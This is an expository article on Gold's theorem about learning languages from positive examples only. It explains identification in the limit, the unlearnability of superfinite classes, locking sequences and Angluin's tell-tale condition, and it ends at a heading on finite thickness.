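# Gold's theorem and the limits of learning from positive examples

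## Gold's model of learning a language from examples

Gold's theorem is a result in the mathematical theory of learning. It concerns a learner who sees correct sentences of an unknown language, one after another, and is never told that a sentence is wrong. If the language could be any finite set of sentences, or one particular infinite set, then no method of guessing will settle on the right language in every case. E. Mark Gold, an American mathematician and computer scientist, described the underlying model of learning in a 1964 memorandum for the RAND Corporation. The model became known through his 1967 paper, "Language Identification in the Limit".

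Linguists, psychologists and philosophers took up the theorem because young children seem to learn their first language mostly from correct speech. Johnson (2004), in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*, argued that a series of published claims about the theorem were false, often because an author had misunderstood Gold's assumptions. A learning problem of Gold's kind specifies the possible targets, the evidence, the learner and the test of success, and changing any one of these can make an impossible problem easy.

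Gold's model works like a guessing game. Shafer (2021) introduces it with numbers in *Language Identification in the Limit*, a set of Berkeley lecture notes. A teacher has a set of whole numbers in mind and reveals its members one at a time. After each number, the learner guesses the whole set. The learner guesses {6} after hearing 6, then the multiples of 6 after hearing 18. The learner keeps that guess after hearing 60, but changes it to the even numbers after hearing 14, which is not a multiple of 6. The teacher never comments on a guess. Shafer compares the learner to a scientist, since an observation can refute a hypothesis but never confirm one outright.

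### Where the question came from

Gold asked whether the information a learner receives is enough to identify the unknown language among the possible ones. He had both children and linguists in mind, according to Horning's *A Study of Grammatical Inference* (1969), a Stanford doctoral thesis that surveys the early work. Horning dates the formal problem to 1957, when Noam Chomsky described a "discovery procedure", a mechanical method that takes a body of utterances and returns a grammar for them. Chomsky doubted that anyone could state one rigorously enough to be of practical use.

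Chomsky and the psychologist George Miller worked out a method in 1957 for finite-state grammars, the simplest kind in common use. Two years later Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of the theory of induction, extended it to context-free grammars, which allow phrases nested inside phrases. Solomonoff's procedure looks for parts of a sentence that can repeat. It removes two stretches from a sample sentence, one on each side of a middle part, and a teacher judges whether the remainder is still acceptable. If it is, the procedure puts the pair back two times, then three, and the teacher judges the results. After enough approvals, the procedure treats the pair as something the grammar can repeat any number of times. Horning objected to such methods because nobody could say in what sense their answers were best, or show that the answers would improve as the sample grew.

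Solomonoff's later theory, from 1964, treated all induction as continuing a long sequence of symbols and ranked the possible explanations by probability. Horning thought that this theory and Gold's complemented each other. Solomonoff sought the most probable answer given the evidence so far but left open whether successive answers would converge on the truth, while Gold required convergence on a correct answer, however long it took.

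Horning's survey groups this work by method, which does not show that Gold borrowed from any of it. A more direct precursor is Gold's own 1965 paper on "limiting recursion". *Grammatical Complexity and Inference* (Feldman, Gips and colleagues, 1969) derives his test of success from that paper. An ordinary computation must halt and give its answer, but a limiting computation may revise its answer as long as the revisions eventually stop. This looser rule makes it possible to answer some questions that ordinary computation cannot. For example, no ordinary computation can decide, for every program, whether that program will ever halt. A limiting computation can run the program, answer "no" while it keeps going, and switch to "yes" if it stops. The answer changes at most once and ends up correct, but someone who sees "no" cannot tell whether it will change later.

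### Languages, texts and informants

A string is a finite sequence of symbols from a fixed, finite alphabet, and a language is any set of strings, finite or infinite. Under this definition, English is the set of its grammatical sentences. A class is a set of languages. One language in the class is the target, and the learner's task is to identify it. The learner can be designed with complete knowledge of the class.

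Gold's abstract, reprinted in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography, defines two basic kinds of evidence. One is a text, an infinite sequence that contains every string of the language at least once and, because Gold excluded noise, no other strings. The strings may come in any order and may repeat, so even a language of three strings has infinitely long texts. Fairness requires every string to appear eventually. If the teacher could leave one out forever, Shafer points out, the learner would have no way of knowing that it belonged to the language. But there is no deadline, so a text may begin with a million repetitions of one string before a second appears.

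An informant presents every possible string over the alphabet and labels each as in or out of the target, so the learner gets negative evidence as well as positive. Gold's texts could be arbitrary sequences, sequences generated by some program, or sequences generated by a more restricted "primitive recursive" program. His informants also came in three types, but Johnson reports that these are equivalent: if a learner can succeed on a class with one type, some learner can succeed on it with either of the others.

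The learner is a function that takes the finite run of examples seen so far and outputs a guess at the target. Gold required this function to be computable. Its guesses could be either testers, which are programs that decide whether any given string is in the language, or generators, which are programs that list the language's strings. Johnson drops the computability requirement and allows any function as a learner. This makes an impossibility proof stronger, because anything impossible for every function is also impossible for every program. It also allows the learner any memory, bias or strategy that a function can represent.

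### Three tests of success

Gold's main criterion is identification in the limit. A class is identifiable in the limit from text if there is a learner *f* that satisfies the following condition:

For every language L in the class and every text s₁, s₂, s₃, … for L, there is a time N such that f(s₁, …, sₙ) = L for all n ≥ N.

Informally, the learner makes only finitely many wrong guesses, then keeps a correct one forever. The definition for an informant is the same, except that the learner receives labelled strings instead of a text. When guesses are grammars or programs, one language has many possible names, and Feldman and colleagues' formal version also requires the learner to stop switching between them.

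The order of the phrases in this condition matters. The learner comes first, so a single function must work for every language in the class. It must succeed on every text, including unhelpful and repetitive ones. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan express the same requirement in *Language Generation in the Limit* (2024) by imagining an adversary who lists the strings. The time N comes last, so it may depend on both the language and the text, and it need not have an upper bound even for a single language.

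Gold contrasted this criterion with two stricter ones. In finite identification, the learner must at some point announce a guess as final, and the guess must be right. In fixed-time identification, the learner must be right after a number of examples laid down in advance. Some very small classes are enough to separate the three:

- Take the class whose two languages are {a} and {b}. The first example settles the matter, so the learner meets a deadline of one example.
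- Take {a, b} and {a, c}. A text may repeat *a* past any deadline, and fixed-time identification fails. Sooner or later, though, *b* or *c* must appear, and the learner can then announce the answer with certainty.
- Take {a} and {a, b}. If the target is {a}, the learner sees *a* for ever. An announcement after any number of *a*'s would be premature, because *b* could come next. Finite identification fails, yet a learner who guesses {a} until *b* appears, and {a, b} from then on, succeeds in the limit.

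No learner can be sure of meeting a fixed deadline if two languages in the class share a string. For a deadline of n examples, Johnson fills the first n places of a text with shared strings. If the learner then guesses one of the two languages, the rest of the text can be chosen to make it a text for the other, so the learner has missed the deadline on a legitimate text. Very few interesting classes consist of languages that never overlap, so very few are identifiable in a fixed time.

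A learner can rarely tell when it has found the right language. Feldman and colleagues note that even for the class of all finite languages, a learner cannot stop and show that its answer is right, because a text can repeat old strings for any length of time before presenting a new one. Identification in the limit doesn't require the learner to signal success, so a learner may be right for a long time without being able to know it.

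### A learner for every finite language

Under the weaker test, a learner can easily learn any finite language by guessing the set of strings seen so far. If the target is {a, b, ab} and the text begins a, a, b, a, ab, the guesses are {a}, {a}, {a, b}, {a, b}, {a, b, ab}. The last guess never changes, because every later string is already in it.

Shafer gives the general proof. Each string w of the target L first appears in the text at some position m(w). Because L is finite, these positions have a maximum, N. From time N on, the learner has seen every string of L and nothing outside L, so it guesses L. N depends on the text, which the definition allows.

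This learner does not generalise. Each of its guesses is a finite set, so if the target is infinite, every guess is wrong, and the guesses keep changing as new strings arrive. To learn an infinite language, a learner must at some point guess that the target contains strings it has not yet seen.

### Guessing from a list

Gold used a more flexible method, identification by enumeration, in several of his proofs. The learner has a list L₁, L₂, L₃, … of the languages in the class and, at each step, guesses the first one that is consistent with the data so far. The method needs a class whose languages can be listed this way and, if a program is to carry it out, a way to check whether a given string belongs to a given language on the list.

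This method always works with an informant. If the target first appears at position j, the learner never moves past Lⱼ, since no data can contradict the target. Each of the j − 1 earlier languages differs from the target on at least one string. The informant eventually presents that string with its correct label, which permanently rules out the wrong language. After finitely many eliminations, Lⱼ is the first language remaining.

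With a text, the elimination can fail. Positive examples contradict a wrong language Lₖ only if the target has some string that Lₖ lacks. If Lₖ is a proper superset of the target, every example is consistent with it. If such an Lₖ comes before the target in the list, the learner may reach it and stay there for ever, which Shafer calls over-generalisation. Identification by enumeration therefore succeeds on texts exactly when the list places every language after all of its proper subsets in the class.

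Such a list exists for the finite languages. We can number all strings 0, 1, 2, and so on, and give each finite language a code equal to the sum of 2ⁱ over the numbers i of its strings. Removing a string from a language lowers its code, so a list ordered by code places each language after all its proper subsets. The first language on this list that contains the data is the set of strings seen so far, which is what the simple learner described above guesses.

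Some classes of infinite languages can also be learned from positive examples. One of Shafer's examples is the class of all sets that contain every positive whole number except one. The learner can list these sets by the missing number, starting with all but 1, then all but 2. Any order would work, because none of these sets contains another. If the target is all numbers but 4, the text must eventually include 1, 2 and 3, which rules out the first three sets. The learner then guesses "all but 4" and keeps that guess.

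This method fails if the class also includes the set of all positive whole numbers. Wherever that set appears in the list, infinitely many of the other sets come after it. If the target is one of those, the learner eventually guesses the set of all positive whole numbers and never changes its guess, because no example contradicts it. No other method can identify the enlarged class either, which Shafer leaves for the reader to prove.

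But a class can be learnable even when enumeration fails. One example is the class containing the set of all whole numbers and every one-member set, {1}, {2}, {3} and so on. The large set again precedes infinitely many of its subsets in any list, so enumeration again fails. But a learner can succeed by guessing the one-member set while only one number has appeared, and the set of all whole numbers once a second number appears. Some condition other than the existence of a good list must therefore separate the classes that a learner can identify from those that no learner can.

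In the passage that Horning quotes, Gold stated the enumeration rule for an unknown "object", not specifically for a language, and the rule has a long history outside the study of grammar. The textbook chapter *Beyond Identification by Enumeration* treats it as a strategy for learning functions. Learning a function from its values is like learning from an informant, because an example such as f(3) = 5 rules out every function with a different value at 3. The complete table of one function's values is never a proper part of another's, so a learner with a list of candidate functions cannot get stuck on one that is too large.

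According to Horning, Gold also proved that no other guessing rule is uniformly better than identification by enumeration. This result concerns what is possible in principle, but Horning wanted procedures that a computer could run, and he ruled out operations that require a pass through all grammars.

### What can be unlearnable

Unlearnability in Gold's sense is a property of classes of languages. Any single language is learnable, because a function that ignores its input and always guesses that language will identify it. A class is unlearnable when no single learner can identify every language in it, even though each language has some learner that identifies it.

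Whether a class of languages is learnable in Gold's model depends on how the languages relate to one another, not on the internal structure of each language. Johnson makes this point against a common reading of Gold's result, found in *Rethinking Innateness* (1996), where Jeffrey Elman and colleagues wrote that sentences with relative clauses have the kind of structure that may make a language unlearnable according to Gold. An infinite class in which no two languages share a sentence is learnable from the first example, however complex each language is, but a class of very simple languages can be unlearnable if they nest inside each other in certain ways. By definition, a learner who identifies a class also identifies every smaller class within it, so adding languages to a class can never make it easier to learn.

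The model also allows the learner to observe more than strings of words. Psychologists have objected that Gold's learner receives sentences in isolation, without the tone of voice, setting and social exchange that a child has to go on. Gold himself called his languages "too simple to do anything with". Johnson replies that the alphabet may include symbols for meaning, intonation and context, so that a single "sentence" records an utterance together with its circumstances. The proof of Gold's theorem assumes nothing about the items except that the learner can tell them apart. Shafer similarly turns functions into languages by treating a function as the set of its input–output pairs. A sequence such as 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 becomes a set of statements like "the third item is 5", which may reach the learner out of order.

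Gold's 1967 paper includes an abstract model of identification, which Johnson recommends for clarifying how the information must be connected to the right answer. The model replaces languages with objects. Each object comes with the infinite sequences of information that may describe it, and the learner names an object after every new item. Identification requires that no infinite sequence describe two different objects, because the learner would make the same guesses in both cases and could not be right in both.

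A complete text determines the target language, because the strings that occur in it are exactly the strings of that language. But at any moment the learner has seen only a finite initial part of the text, and that part could also begin a text for any larger language that contains the target.

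## Why no learner can handle every finite language and one infinite language

A class of languages is superfinite if it contains every finite language over its alphabet and at least one infinite language. Gold proved that no learner can identify a superfinite class in the limit from text. At any point, the strings a learner has seen from the infinite language also make up a finite language in the class, and no rule for choosing between the two languages works in every case.

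Gold stated this as Theorem I.8 of his 1967 paper. As Johnson quotes it, the theorem is restricted to "recursive" texts, which a computer program can produce, and to learners whose guesses are generators. Both restrictions make the theorem stronger. A learner that fails on a recursive text still fails when other texts are allowed too. Guessing testers instead of generators doesn't help either, because a program can turn any tester into a generator by running it on every string in turn and printing the strings it accepts. Any learner that succeeded with testers could therefore be turned into one that succeeds with generators.

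A small class is enough to show why learners fail. The alphabet has one symbol, *a*, and aⁿ stands for a string of n *a*'s. The class contains these languages:

- L₁ = {a}, L₂ = {a, aa}, L₃ = {a, aa, aaa} and so on, so that Lₙ contains every string from *a* up to aⁿ.
- L∞ = {a, aa, aaa, …}, which contains every string of one or more *a*'s.

This class is not superfinite, because it lacks finite languages such as {aa}. But any superfinite class that contains L∞ also contains every Lₙ, so if this class has no learner, no such superfinite class has one either.

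### Three attempts

One natural learner always guesses the smallest language in the class that contains all the examples so far. If the longest string so far is aᵐ, it guesses Lₘ. Like the earlier learner for finite languages, it identifies every Lₙ but never guesses L∞. On the text a, aa, aaa, …, it guesses L₁, L₂, L₃, … and never stops changing its guess.

A learner that guesses the smallest consistent language until it has seen k different strings, and L∞ from then on, can identify L∞ but fails on Lₖ and every larger finite language. With k = 3, it identifies L₁, L₂ and L∞. It fails on L₃ because any text for L₃ eventually contains three different strings. The learner then switches to L∞, and no later example contradicts that guess. Raising k to a million lets the learner identify every language up to L₉₉₉₉₉₉, but it still fails on all the larger finite ones.

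A more flexible learner could guess L∞ whenever a new string appears, then return to the smallest consistent language after 1,000 examples in a row with nothing new. Johnson mentions a strategy of this kind among the biases a learner might have. It succeeds on every finite language in the class, because a text for Lₙ eventually runs out of new strings. It also succeeds on L∞ if new strings keep arriving quickly enough. But a text for L∞ may present *a* 2,000 times, then *aa* 2,000 times, and so on, in which case the learner switches between L∞ and finite languages forever.

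### A text that defeats any learner

A single recipe produces a bad text for each of these learners, and for every other one. Let f be any learner for the class. We build a sequence of examples in stages:

1. Present *a* again and again until f guesses L₁.
2. Present *aa* again and again until f guesses L₂.
3. Continue in the same way. At stage n, present aⁿ until f guesses Lₙ, then begin stage n + 1.

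Suppose first that some stage n never ends. The sequence then consists of the strings *a* to aⁿ⁻¹ from the earlier stages, followed by aⁿ forever. It contains every string of Lₙ and no others, so it is a text for Lₙ. But f never guesses Lₙ during stage n, so f does not identify Lₙ.

Now suppose that every stage ends. Then aⁿ appears for every n, and the sequence is a text for L∞. Stage 1 ends with the guess L₁, stage 2 with the guess L₂, and so on. The target is L∞, so f makes infinitely many wrong guesses and does not identify L∞.

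In either case, f fails on a language in the class. Since f could be any function, no learner identifies the class.

For the learner that guesses the smallest consistent language, each stage of the recipe takes one example, and the text is a, aa, aaa, …. For the learner that jumps at three different strings, stages 1 and 2 take one example each and stage 3 never ends, so the recipe gives the text a, aa, aaa, aaa, aaa, … for L₃. For the learner that waits through 1,000 examples, each stage takes 1,001.

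Johnson points out that the recipe does not literally require a teacher who can read the learner's mind. A learner is a function, so its response to every finite run of examples is fixed from the start, and the bad text exists whether or not anyone could find it. But the text depends on the learner. No single text defeats all learners, because a learner that always guesses the language of that text will succeed on it.

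The same proof works for any superfinite class. Let L be an infinite language in the class and list its strings, without repetition, as w₁, w₂, w₃, …. The sets {w₁}, {w₁, w₂}, {w₁, w₂, w₃} and so on are finite, so they belong to the class. They replace L₁, L₂, L₃, … in the recipe, and L replaces L∞.

The union of two learnable classes can therefore be unlearnable. The class of all finite languages has a learner, and so does the class whose only member is L∞, but no learner identifies every language in their union. Adding any new language to the class of all finite languages makes it unlearnable, since the new language must be infinite.

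### Locking sequences

A second proof uses locking sequences, which Blum and Blum (1975) introduced in *Toward a Mathematical Theory of Inductive Inference*. A locking sequence for a language L is a finite sequence of examples from L after which the learner guesses L and keeps guessing L, whatever further examples from L it sees.

Having a locking sequence is a stronger condition than settling on a correct guess, because a locking sequence fixes the guess for every continuation within L, while a learner settles on one particular text. For the learner that guesses L∞ after three different strings, the sequence a, aa, aaa is a locking sequence for L∞. The learner that waits through 1,000 examples has no locking sequence for L∞, because 1,000 repetitions of an old string make it give up that guess.

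This second learner also fails to identify L∞. The two facts are connected because a learner that identifies a language L from every text must have a locking sequence for L. Shafer proves this by assuming no such sequence exists and constructing a text on which the learner never settles.

1. If a finite run of examples from L fixes the learner's guess against all further examples from L, that guess must be L. Otherwise we could continue the run with a complete text for L. The whole sequence would be a text for L on which the learner stays with a wrong guess, although we assumed that it identifies L.
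2. So if L has no locking sequence, no finite run fixes the guess at all. After any run of examples from L, we can add some further examples from L that make the learner change its guess.
3. Take any text p₁, p₂, p₃, … for L. Present p₁, then add examples that make the guess change. Present p₂, then again add examples that make the guess change, and continue in this way.

The resulting sequence includes every pᵢ, and therefore every string of L. All the added examples also come from L, so the sequence is a text for L. But the learner changes its guess infinitely often on this text, which contradicts the assumption that it identifies L.

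To prove Gold's theorem, suppose a learner identifies every language in a superfinite class, and let L be an infinite language in that class. The learner has a locking sequence for L. The set S of strings in that sequence is finite, so it also belongs to the class. Now consider a text for S that presents the locking sequence and then repeats its first string forever. Every example in this text also comes from L, so the learner keeps guessing L after the locking sequence. This guess is wrong because L is infinite and S is finite, so the learner fails on S.

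For the small class of languages Lₙ, we need one more step, because the strings in a locking sequence might be *a* and *aaa*, and {a, aaa} is not in the class. Adding examples from L∞ to a locking sequence for L∞ always gives another locking sequence, so we can add the missing shorter strings, here *aa*, to get a text for L₃ on which the learner stays with L∞.

The proof by stages starts from a learner that succeeds on the finite languages and produces a text for the infinite language on which the learner fails. The locking-sequence proof starts from a learner that succeeds on the infinite language and finds a finite language on which it fails. The second argument also shows why Gold could restrict his theorem to texts that a program can produce. If the learner is a program, another program can try one finite run of examples after another, looking for one that changes the learner's guess.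 This search only has to compare the learner's guesses with each other, not work out which language a guessed generator lists, which no program can do in general.

### Ascending chains

Johnson identifies what the proof by stages needs and calls it the Gold Property. A class has this property if it contains

- an infinite ascending chain L₁ ⊂ L₂ ⊂ L₃ ⊂ …, in which each language is a proper subset of the next, and
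- the union of the chain, a language L∞ that contains exactly the strings that occur in at least one Lₙ.

Johnson proves that no class of languages with the Gold Property is learnable. A class has this property if it contains an infinite sequence of languages, each strictly contained in the next, along with the union of the sequence. The class may contain any number of other languages as well. Every superfinite class has the property because it contains all finite languages and at least one infinite language L. If w₁, w₂, … are the distinct sentences of L, then the sets {w₁}, {w₁, w₂}, … form such a sequence, and their union is L.

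In the general case, the languages in the chain may be infinite, so repeating one string no longer completes a text for Lₙ. At stage n, we instead go through a text for Lₙ until the learner guesses Lₙ. But each stage stops after finitely many examples, so some string of L∞ might never appear, and the whole sequence would then not be a text for L∞. To prevent this, we list the strings of L∞ as w₁, w₂, w₃, … and begin stage n with whichever of the first n strings belong to Lₙ. Every string of L∞ belongs to all the languages in the chain from some point on, so it eventually appears.

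*Language Generation in the Limit* contains an example with no finite languages at all. Kleinberg and Mullainathan use whole numbers, including negative ones, in place of strings. Their class consists of all infinite arithmetic progressions with increasing terms, such as {3, 5, 7, …}, together with all progressions that extend without limit in both directions. Some of these form a chain:

{0, 1, 2, …} ⊂ {−1, 0, 1, …} ⊂ {−2, −1, 0, …} ⊂ …

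The union of this chain is the set of all whole numbers, which also belongs to the class. A text that defeats any given learner can be built in stages. If the examples so far are the numbers from −5 to 20, the next stage presents −6 and then 21, 22, 23 and so on, until the learner guesses {−6, −5, −4, …}. The learner must eventually make this guess, because otherwise the examples would continue as a text for exactly that set and the learner would fail on it. The following stage then starts with −7. The examples eventually include every whole number, but the learner guesses sets with a smallest member infinitely often.

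A class can be unlearnable without having the Gold Property. One such class is Shafer's earlier example, the set of all positive whole numbers together with every set that leaves out exactly one of them. It contains no infinite ascending chain, but a locking sequence proves that it is unlearnable. A learner that identifies the set of all positive whole numbers has a locking sequence for that set. The sequence is finite, so some number, say 58, does not occur in it. Continuing the sequence with all the positive whole numbers except 58 produces a text for "all but 58", but the learner keeps guessing the full set.

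Therefore, if a class is learnable, no language in it that is a proper subset of L contains every string in a locking sequence for L. Dana Angluin defined her tell-tale sets by this condition.

### Regular languages and beyond

Gold's theorem immediately covers several standard classes from the theory of grammars. The simplest is the class of regular languages. As Johnson describes them, their grammars need only two kinds of rule. One kind replaces a placeholder with a symbol of the alphabet, and the other replaces a placeholder with a symbol followed by a placeholder. Two rules are enough for L∞, if every string starts from the placeholder A:

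A → a  
A → aA

Using the second rule twice and then the first gives A, aA, aaA, aaa. Every finite language is regular too, because a grammar can generate each of its strings symbol by symbol with separate placeholders. The class of regular languages is therefore superfinite, so no learner can identify it from text.

Context-free grammars allow a placeholder to be replaced by any combination of symbols and placeholders, and context-sensitive grammars can make a replacement depend on the neighbouring symbols. The classes of languages these grammars generate both contain all the regular languages, apart from technicalities about the empty string, so they are unlearnable too. Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles (2007), in *Learning Indexed Families of Recursive Languages from Positive Data*, write that this may seem disappointing, because many applications use regular and context-free languages. They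 suggest that Gold's examples of unlearnable classes may at first have made research on learning in the limit unattractive. The theorem does not rule out learning smaller classes of regular languages that are not superfinite, though some of these may be unlearnable for other reasons.

This table gives Gold's results for text, based on Johnson's summary. Each class contains the one above it. The third column covers arbitrary and recursive text with either kind of guess, and primitive recursive text with testers.

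| Class | Languages in the class | Identifiable from text | Identifiable from primitive recursive text with generators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite | All finite languages | Yes | Yes |
| Superfinite | For example, all finite languages and L∞ | No | Yes |
| Regular | Languages with a regular grammar | No | Yes |
| Context-free | Languages with a context-free grammar | No | Yes |
| Context-sensitive | Languages with a context-sensitive grammar | No | Yes |
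| Primitive recursive | Languages with a membership test that uses only loops of preset length | No | Yes |
| Recursive | Languages for which some program decides membership | No | Yes |
| Recursively enumerable | Languages whose strings some program can list | No | Yes |

### The exception for primitive recursive text

The last column of the table seems to conflict with everything above. In that column, a single learner can identify every language that a program can list, provided that a primitive recursive program produces the text and the learner's guesses are generators. In a primitive recursive program, the number of rounds of each loop is fixed before that loop begins, so the program always finishes.

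The learner applies identification by enumeration to texts instead of languages. An algorithm can list all the primitive recursive programs that turn a position into a string. After n examples, the learner picks the first program on the list whose outputs for positions 1 to n match those examples in order. Some program on the list produces the actual text, and the examples eventually rule out every earlier program that does not, so the learner settles on one that reproduces the text. Over all positions, this program outputs exactly the strings of the target language, so it is a correct generator.

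As in learning functions, the learner cannot get stuck on a guess that is too large, because a text for L₃ and a text for L∞ always differ at some position, even though L₃ is a subset of L∞. A learner designed for texts produced by a limited kind of program can use the order of the examples as information. Even after it finds a correct generator for L₃, it may be unable to determine much about the language, including whether that generator will ever print aaaa.

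This method does not extend to recursive texts in general, because no program can list exactly those programs that return a string for every position. If the learner listed all programs instead, it could wait forever for output from one that never finishes.

The exception also disappears when the guesses must be testers, as Gold showed in Theorem I.9. According to Johnson, this proof is harder because the text on which the learner fails must itself be primitive recursive. One such text repeats aⁿ at stage n while a simulation of the learner runs in the background. It moves on to aⁿ⁺¹ only when the simulation finds a guess from that stage whose tester rejects aⁿ⁺¹. If the simulation never finds one at some stage n, the learner fails on Lₙ. If it finds one at every stage, the learner makes infinitely many wrong guesses about L∞. This construction does not work against generators, because running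 a generator for a finite time cannot establish that it will never print aⁿ⁺¹.

Johnson sees no interesting psychological interpretation of the exception.

### What the proof does not use

Neither proof depends on the complexity of any single language. The languages in the small class contain only strings of *a*'s, and L∞ has a grammar with two rules, while L₂ needs three: A → a, A → aB and B → a. A learner that always prefers the grammar with the fewest rules would guess L∞ as soon as *aa* appeared, and would fail on L₂ and every larger finite language. Some cognitive scientists have suggested that a general preference for simple hypotheses would avoid the theorem's conclusion, but the proof also covers learners with such a preference.

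Nor does it matter how much memory or computing power the learner has, since the proof covers every function from examples to guesses.

The number of languages in a class does not determine whether a learner can learn it. For each n, consider the language whose strings have n *a*'s followed by one or more *b*'s. No two of these infinitely many languages share a string, so a learner can identify the language from the first example. For instance, aaabb belongs only to the language for n = 3. This class has as many languages as the unlearnable class made up of L∞ and every Lₙ, since we can pair the members of the two classes one to one.

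Removing languages from the unlearnable class can also make it learnable. Without L∞, the learner that guesses the smallest consistent language identifies all the others. If L∞ stays but the chain stops at L₉₉₉, the learner that switches to guessing L∞ after 1,000 different strings identifies every remaining language. The class is unlearnable only when it contains L∞ and infinitely many of the languages Lₙ.

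## Angluin's condition for classes that can be learned from positive examples

In the class that contains L∞ and only the finite languages L₁ to L₉₉₉, any 1,000 different strings are enough to justify the guess L∞, because no smaller language in the class has that many. Dana Angluin, an American computer scientist, proved in 1980 that the existence of such finite sets decides whether a class is learnable from text. Her paper, "Inductive Inference of Formal Languages from Positive Data", calls them tell-tales. A set T is a tell-tale set for a language L in a class if

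- T is finite,
- every string in T belongs to L, and
- no language in the class contains all of T while being a proper subset of L.

Angluin's theorem applies to classes whose languages we can arrange in a list. In its simplest form, it states that such a class is identifiable in the limit from text exactly when every language in it has a tell-tale set.

A tell-tale set only has to rule out languages in the class that are proper subsets of its own language, since later examples will never contradict a guess that is too large. In the class that contains the set of all whole numbers and every one-member set, {5} is a tell-tale for itself, even though the set of all whole numbers also contains 5. The set {1, 2} is a tell-tale for the set of all whole numbers, because no one-member set contains both numbers.

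Gold's theorem follows directly. Let L be an infinite language in a superfinite class, and let T be any finite subset of L. Then T is itself a language in the class and a proper subset of L, so L has no tell-tale set. The set of all positive whole numbers also has no tell-tale set in the earlier class, which contains it and every set that leaves out exactly one number. For any finite T, one of those smaller sets contains T.

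### A learner that waits for the tell-tale

To prove that tell-tales are sufficient, we list the languages of the class as K₁, K₂, K₃, … and choose a tell-tale set Tᵢ for each Kᵢ. After n examples, the learner guesses the first language among K₁, …, Kₙ that contains every example so far and whose tell-tale set has appeared in full. If there is no such language, it may guess anything.

Suppose the target first appears in the list as Kⱼ. The learner has to rule out every earlier language Kᵢ, and there are two cases.

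- The target contains a string that Kᵢ lacks. That string eventually appears and rules out Kᵢ for good.
- Kᵢ is a proper superset of the target. Then Tᵢ must contain a string outside the target, because otherwise the target would contain Tᵢ and be a proper subset of Kᵢ. This string never appears in the text, so the learner never guesses Kᵢ.

Tⱼ is finite, so all its elements eventually appear in the examples. Once they have appeared and the examples have ruled out the languages in the first case, the learner always guesses Kⱼ.

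This rule is identification by enumeration with one added requirement, which keeps the learner from getting stuck on a set that is too large. Plain enumeration fails on the class that contains every one-member set and the set of all whole numbers. The new learner doesn't guess the set of all whole numbers until it has seen both 1 and 2. If the target is {5}, those numbers never appear, so the learner settles on {5}.

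The other direction follows from the earlier argument about locking sequences. A learner that identifies the class has a locking sequence for each language L, and the strings in that sequence are a tell-tale set for L. If a proper subset of L in the class contained all of these strings, the learner would keep guessing L on some text for that subset.

### Tell-tales that exist and tell-tales that a program can list

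The proof above lets the learner be any function. If the learner must be a program, it also needs a way to find the tell-tale sets. Angluin worked with indexed families of decidable languages, which are lists K₁, K₂, K₃, … for which a single program can decide, given i and a string w, whether w belongs to Kᵢ. The regular, context-free and context-sensitive languages all form such families.

For an indexed family, a computable learner exists exactly when some program can take any i and list the strings of a tell-tale set for Kᵢ. The program doesn't have to indicate when the list is complete. After n examples, the learner runs this program for n steps on each of the first n languages and treats the strings listed so far as the whole tell-tale. It may guess a language that is too large because a string is still missing from the list. But the tell-tale is finite, so the missing string eventually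 appears and the learner drops the guess. Only finitely many languages come before the target, so these mistakes eventually stop.

Conversely, a computable learner for the class gives us a listing program. For a language Kᵢ, the program works as follows:

1. Start with a sequence that consists of one string from Kᵢ.
2. Search for further strings from Kᵢ that would make the learner change its guess if we added them to the sequence.
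3. If the search succeeds, add them. Then take the next string from a fixed list of all strings, add it too if it belongs to Kᵢ, and return to step 2.

The program prints every string that it adds. As in the proof that locking sequences exist, step 2 can't succeed infinitely often for a learner that identifies Kᵢ, so the search eventually finds nothing more. The sequence is then a locking sequence for Kᵢ, and its strings are a tell-tale set. The program keeps searching, so it never signals that the set is complete.

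The two versions of the theorem differ. Angluin found an indexed family in which every language has a tell-tale set but no program can list all of these sets. Only an unrestricted learner, not a computable one, can identify such a class. Lange and colleagues describe a result of Ganesh Baliga, John Case and Sanjay Jain showing that a computable learner can still succeed in a weaker sense. If tell-tale sets exist, it can always reach a point after which every guess correctly describes the target, but it may switch forever between different descriptions of the same language. The version that requires only that tell-tale sets exist also appears in research on generating a language's strings with sufficient variety.

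The existence of tell-tales is enough for a computable learner if the class has M-finite thickness, a property that Sato (1995) studied in *Inductive Inference of Formal Languages*. A language in the class is minimal for a finite set of strings if it contains the set and none of its proper subsets in the class do. The class has M-finite thickness if every nonempty finite set of strings has only finitely many minimal languages, and every language in the class that contains the set includes one of them. The property doesn't guarantee that tell-tales exist, since every class that contains all finite languages has it, including Gold's superfinite classes.

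### Pattern languages

Angluin also introduced a class of mostly infinite languages that a program can learn from positive examples. A pattern is a finite string of constants and variables, such as 0x1x. Its language consists of all the strings made by replacing each variable with a nonempty string of constants, using the same string each time that variable appears. Over the alphabet {0, 1}, replacing x with 0 gives 0010, replacing it with 1 gives 0111, and replacing it with 01 gives 001101. The string 0011 isn't in the language, because x would have to be 0 in one place and 1 in the other.

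Patterns can describe some languages that no context-free grammar can. The pattern xx, for example, generates every string that consists of some string written twice. The pattern x generates the language of all nonempty strings, and every language with exactly one string comes from a pattern without variables. A pattern with a variable always generates infinitely many strings, so the class has no languages with two or three strings, and Gold's theorem doesn't apply.

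Any string fits only finitely many patterns. Each symbol in a pattern contributes at least one symbol to the string, so the pattern can't be longer than the string. There are finitely many constants, and renaming the variables doesn't change the language, so each length allows only finitely many different patterns. The string 01 fits five: 01, 0x, x1, xy and x.

The two shortest strings that 0x1x generates, 0010 and 0111, form a tell-tale set for it. Suppose some pattern q generates both and generates only strings that 0x1x also generates.

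- The pattern q has exactly four symbols. If it had more, it couldn't fit 0010. If it had fewer, replacing each variable with a single constant would give a string shorter than four symbols, which 0x1x can't generate.
- The second and fourth symbols of q are variables, because 0010 and 0111 differ in those places.
- The first symbol is the constant 0 and the third is the constant 1. A variable in either place would let q generate a string that 0x1x doesn't.
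- The two variables are the same. Otherwise q would fit 0011.

So q is 0x1x itself, and no pattern language that contains both strings is a proper subset of its language.

A learner can find this pattern without searching through a list. In 1991, Steffen Lange and Rolf Wiehagen published a fast algorithm that remembers only the pattern it last guessed. It ignores a new string that is longer than the pattern and adopts a shorter one as its new guess. If the lengths match, it keeps the symbols that agree and puts a variable where they differ, reusing the variable wherever the same pair of symbols recurs. From the guess 0010 and the new string 0111, it gets 0x1x. Its guesses along the way need not fit all the data. If the text begins with 001101 and then 0010, the algorithm guesses 0010, which doesn't generate the first example. Zeugmann later analysed the algorithm's total learning time in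 the best, worst and average cases.

### Finite thickness and finite elasticity

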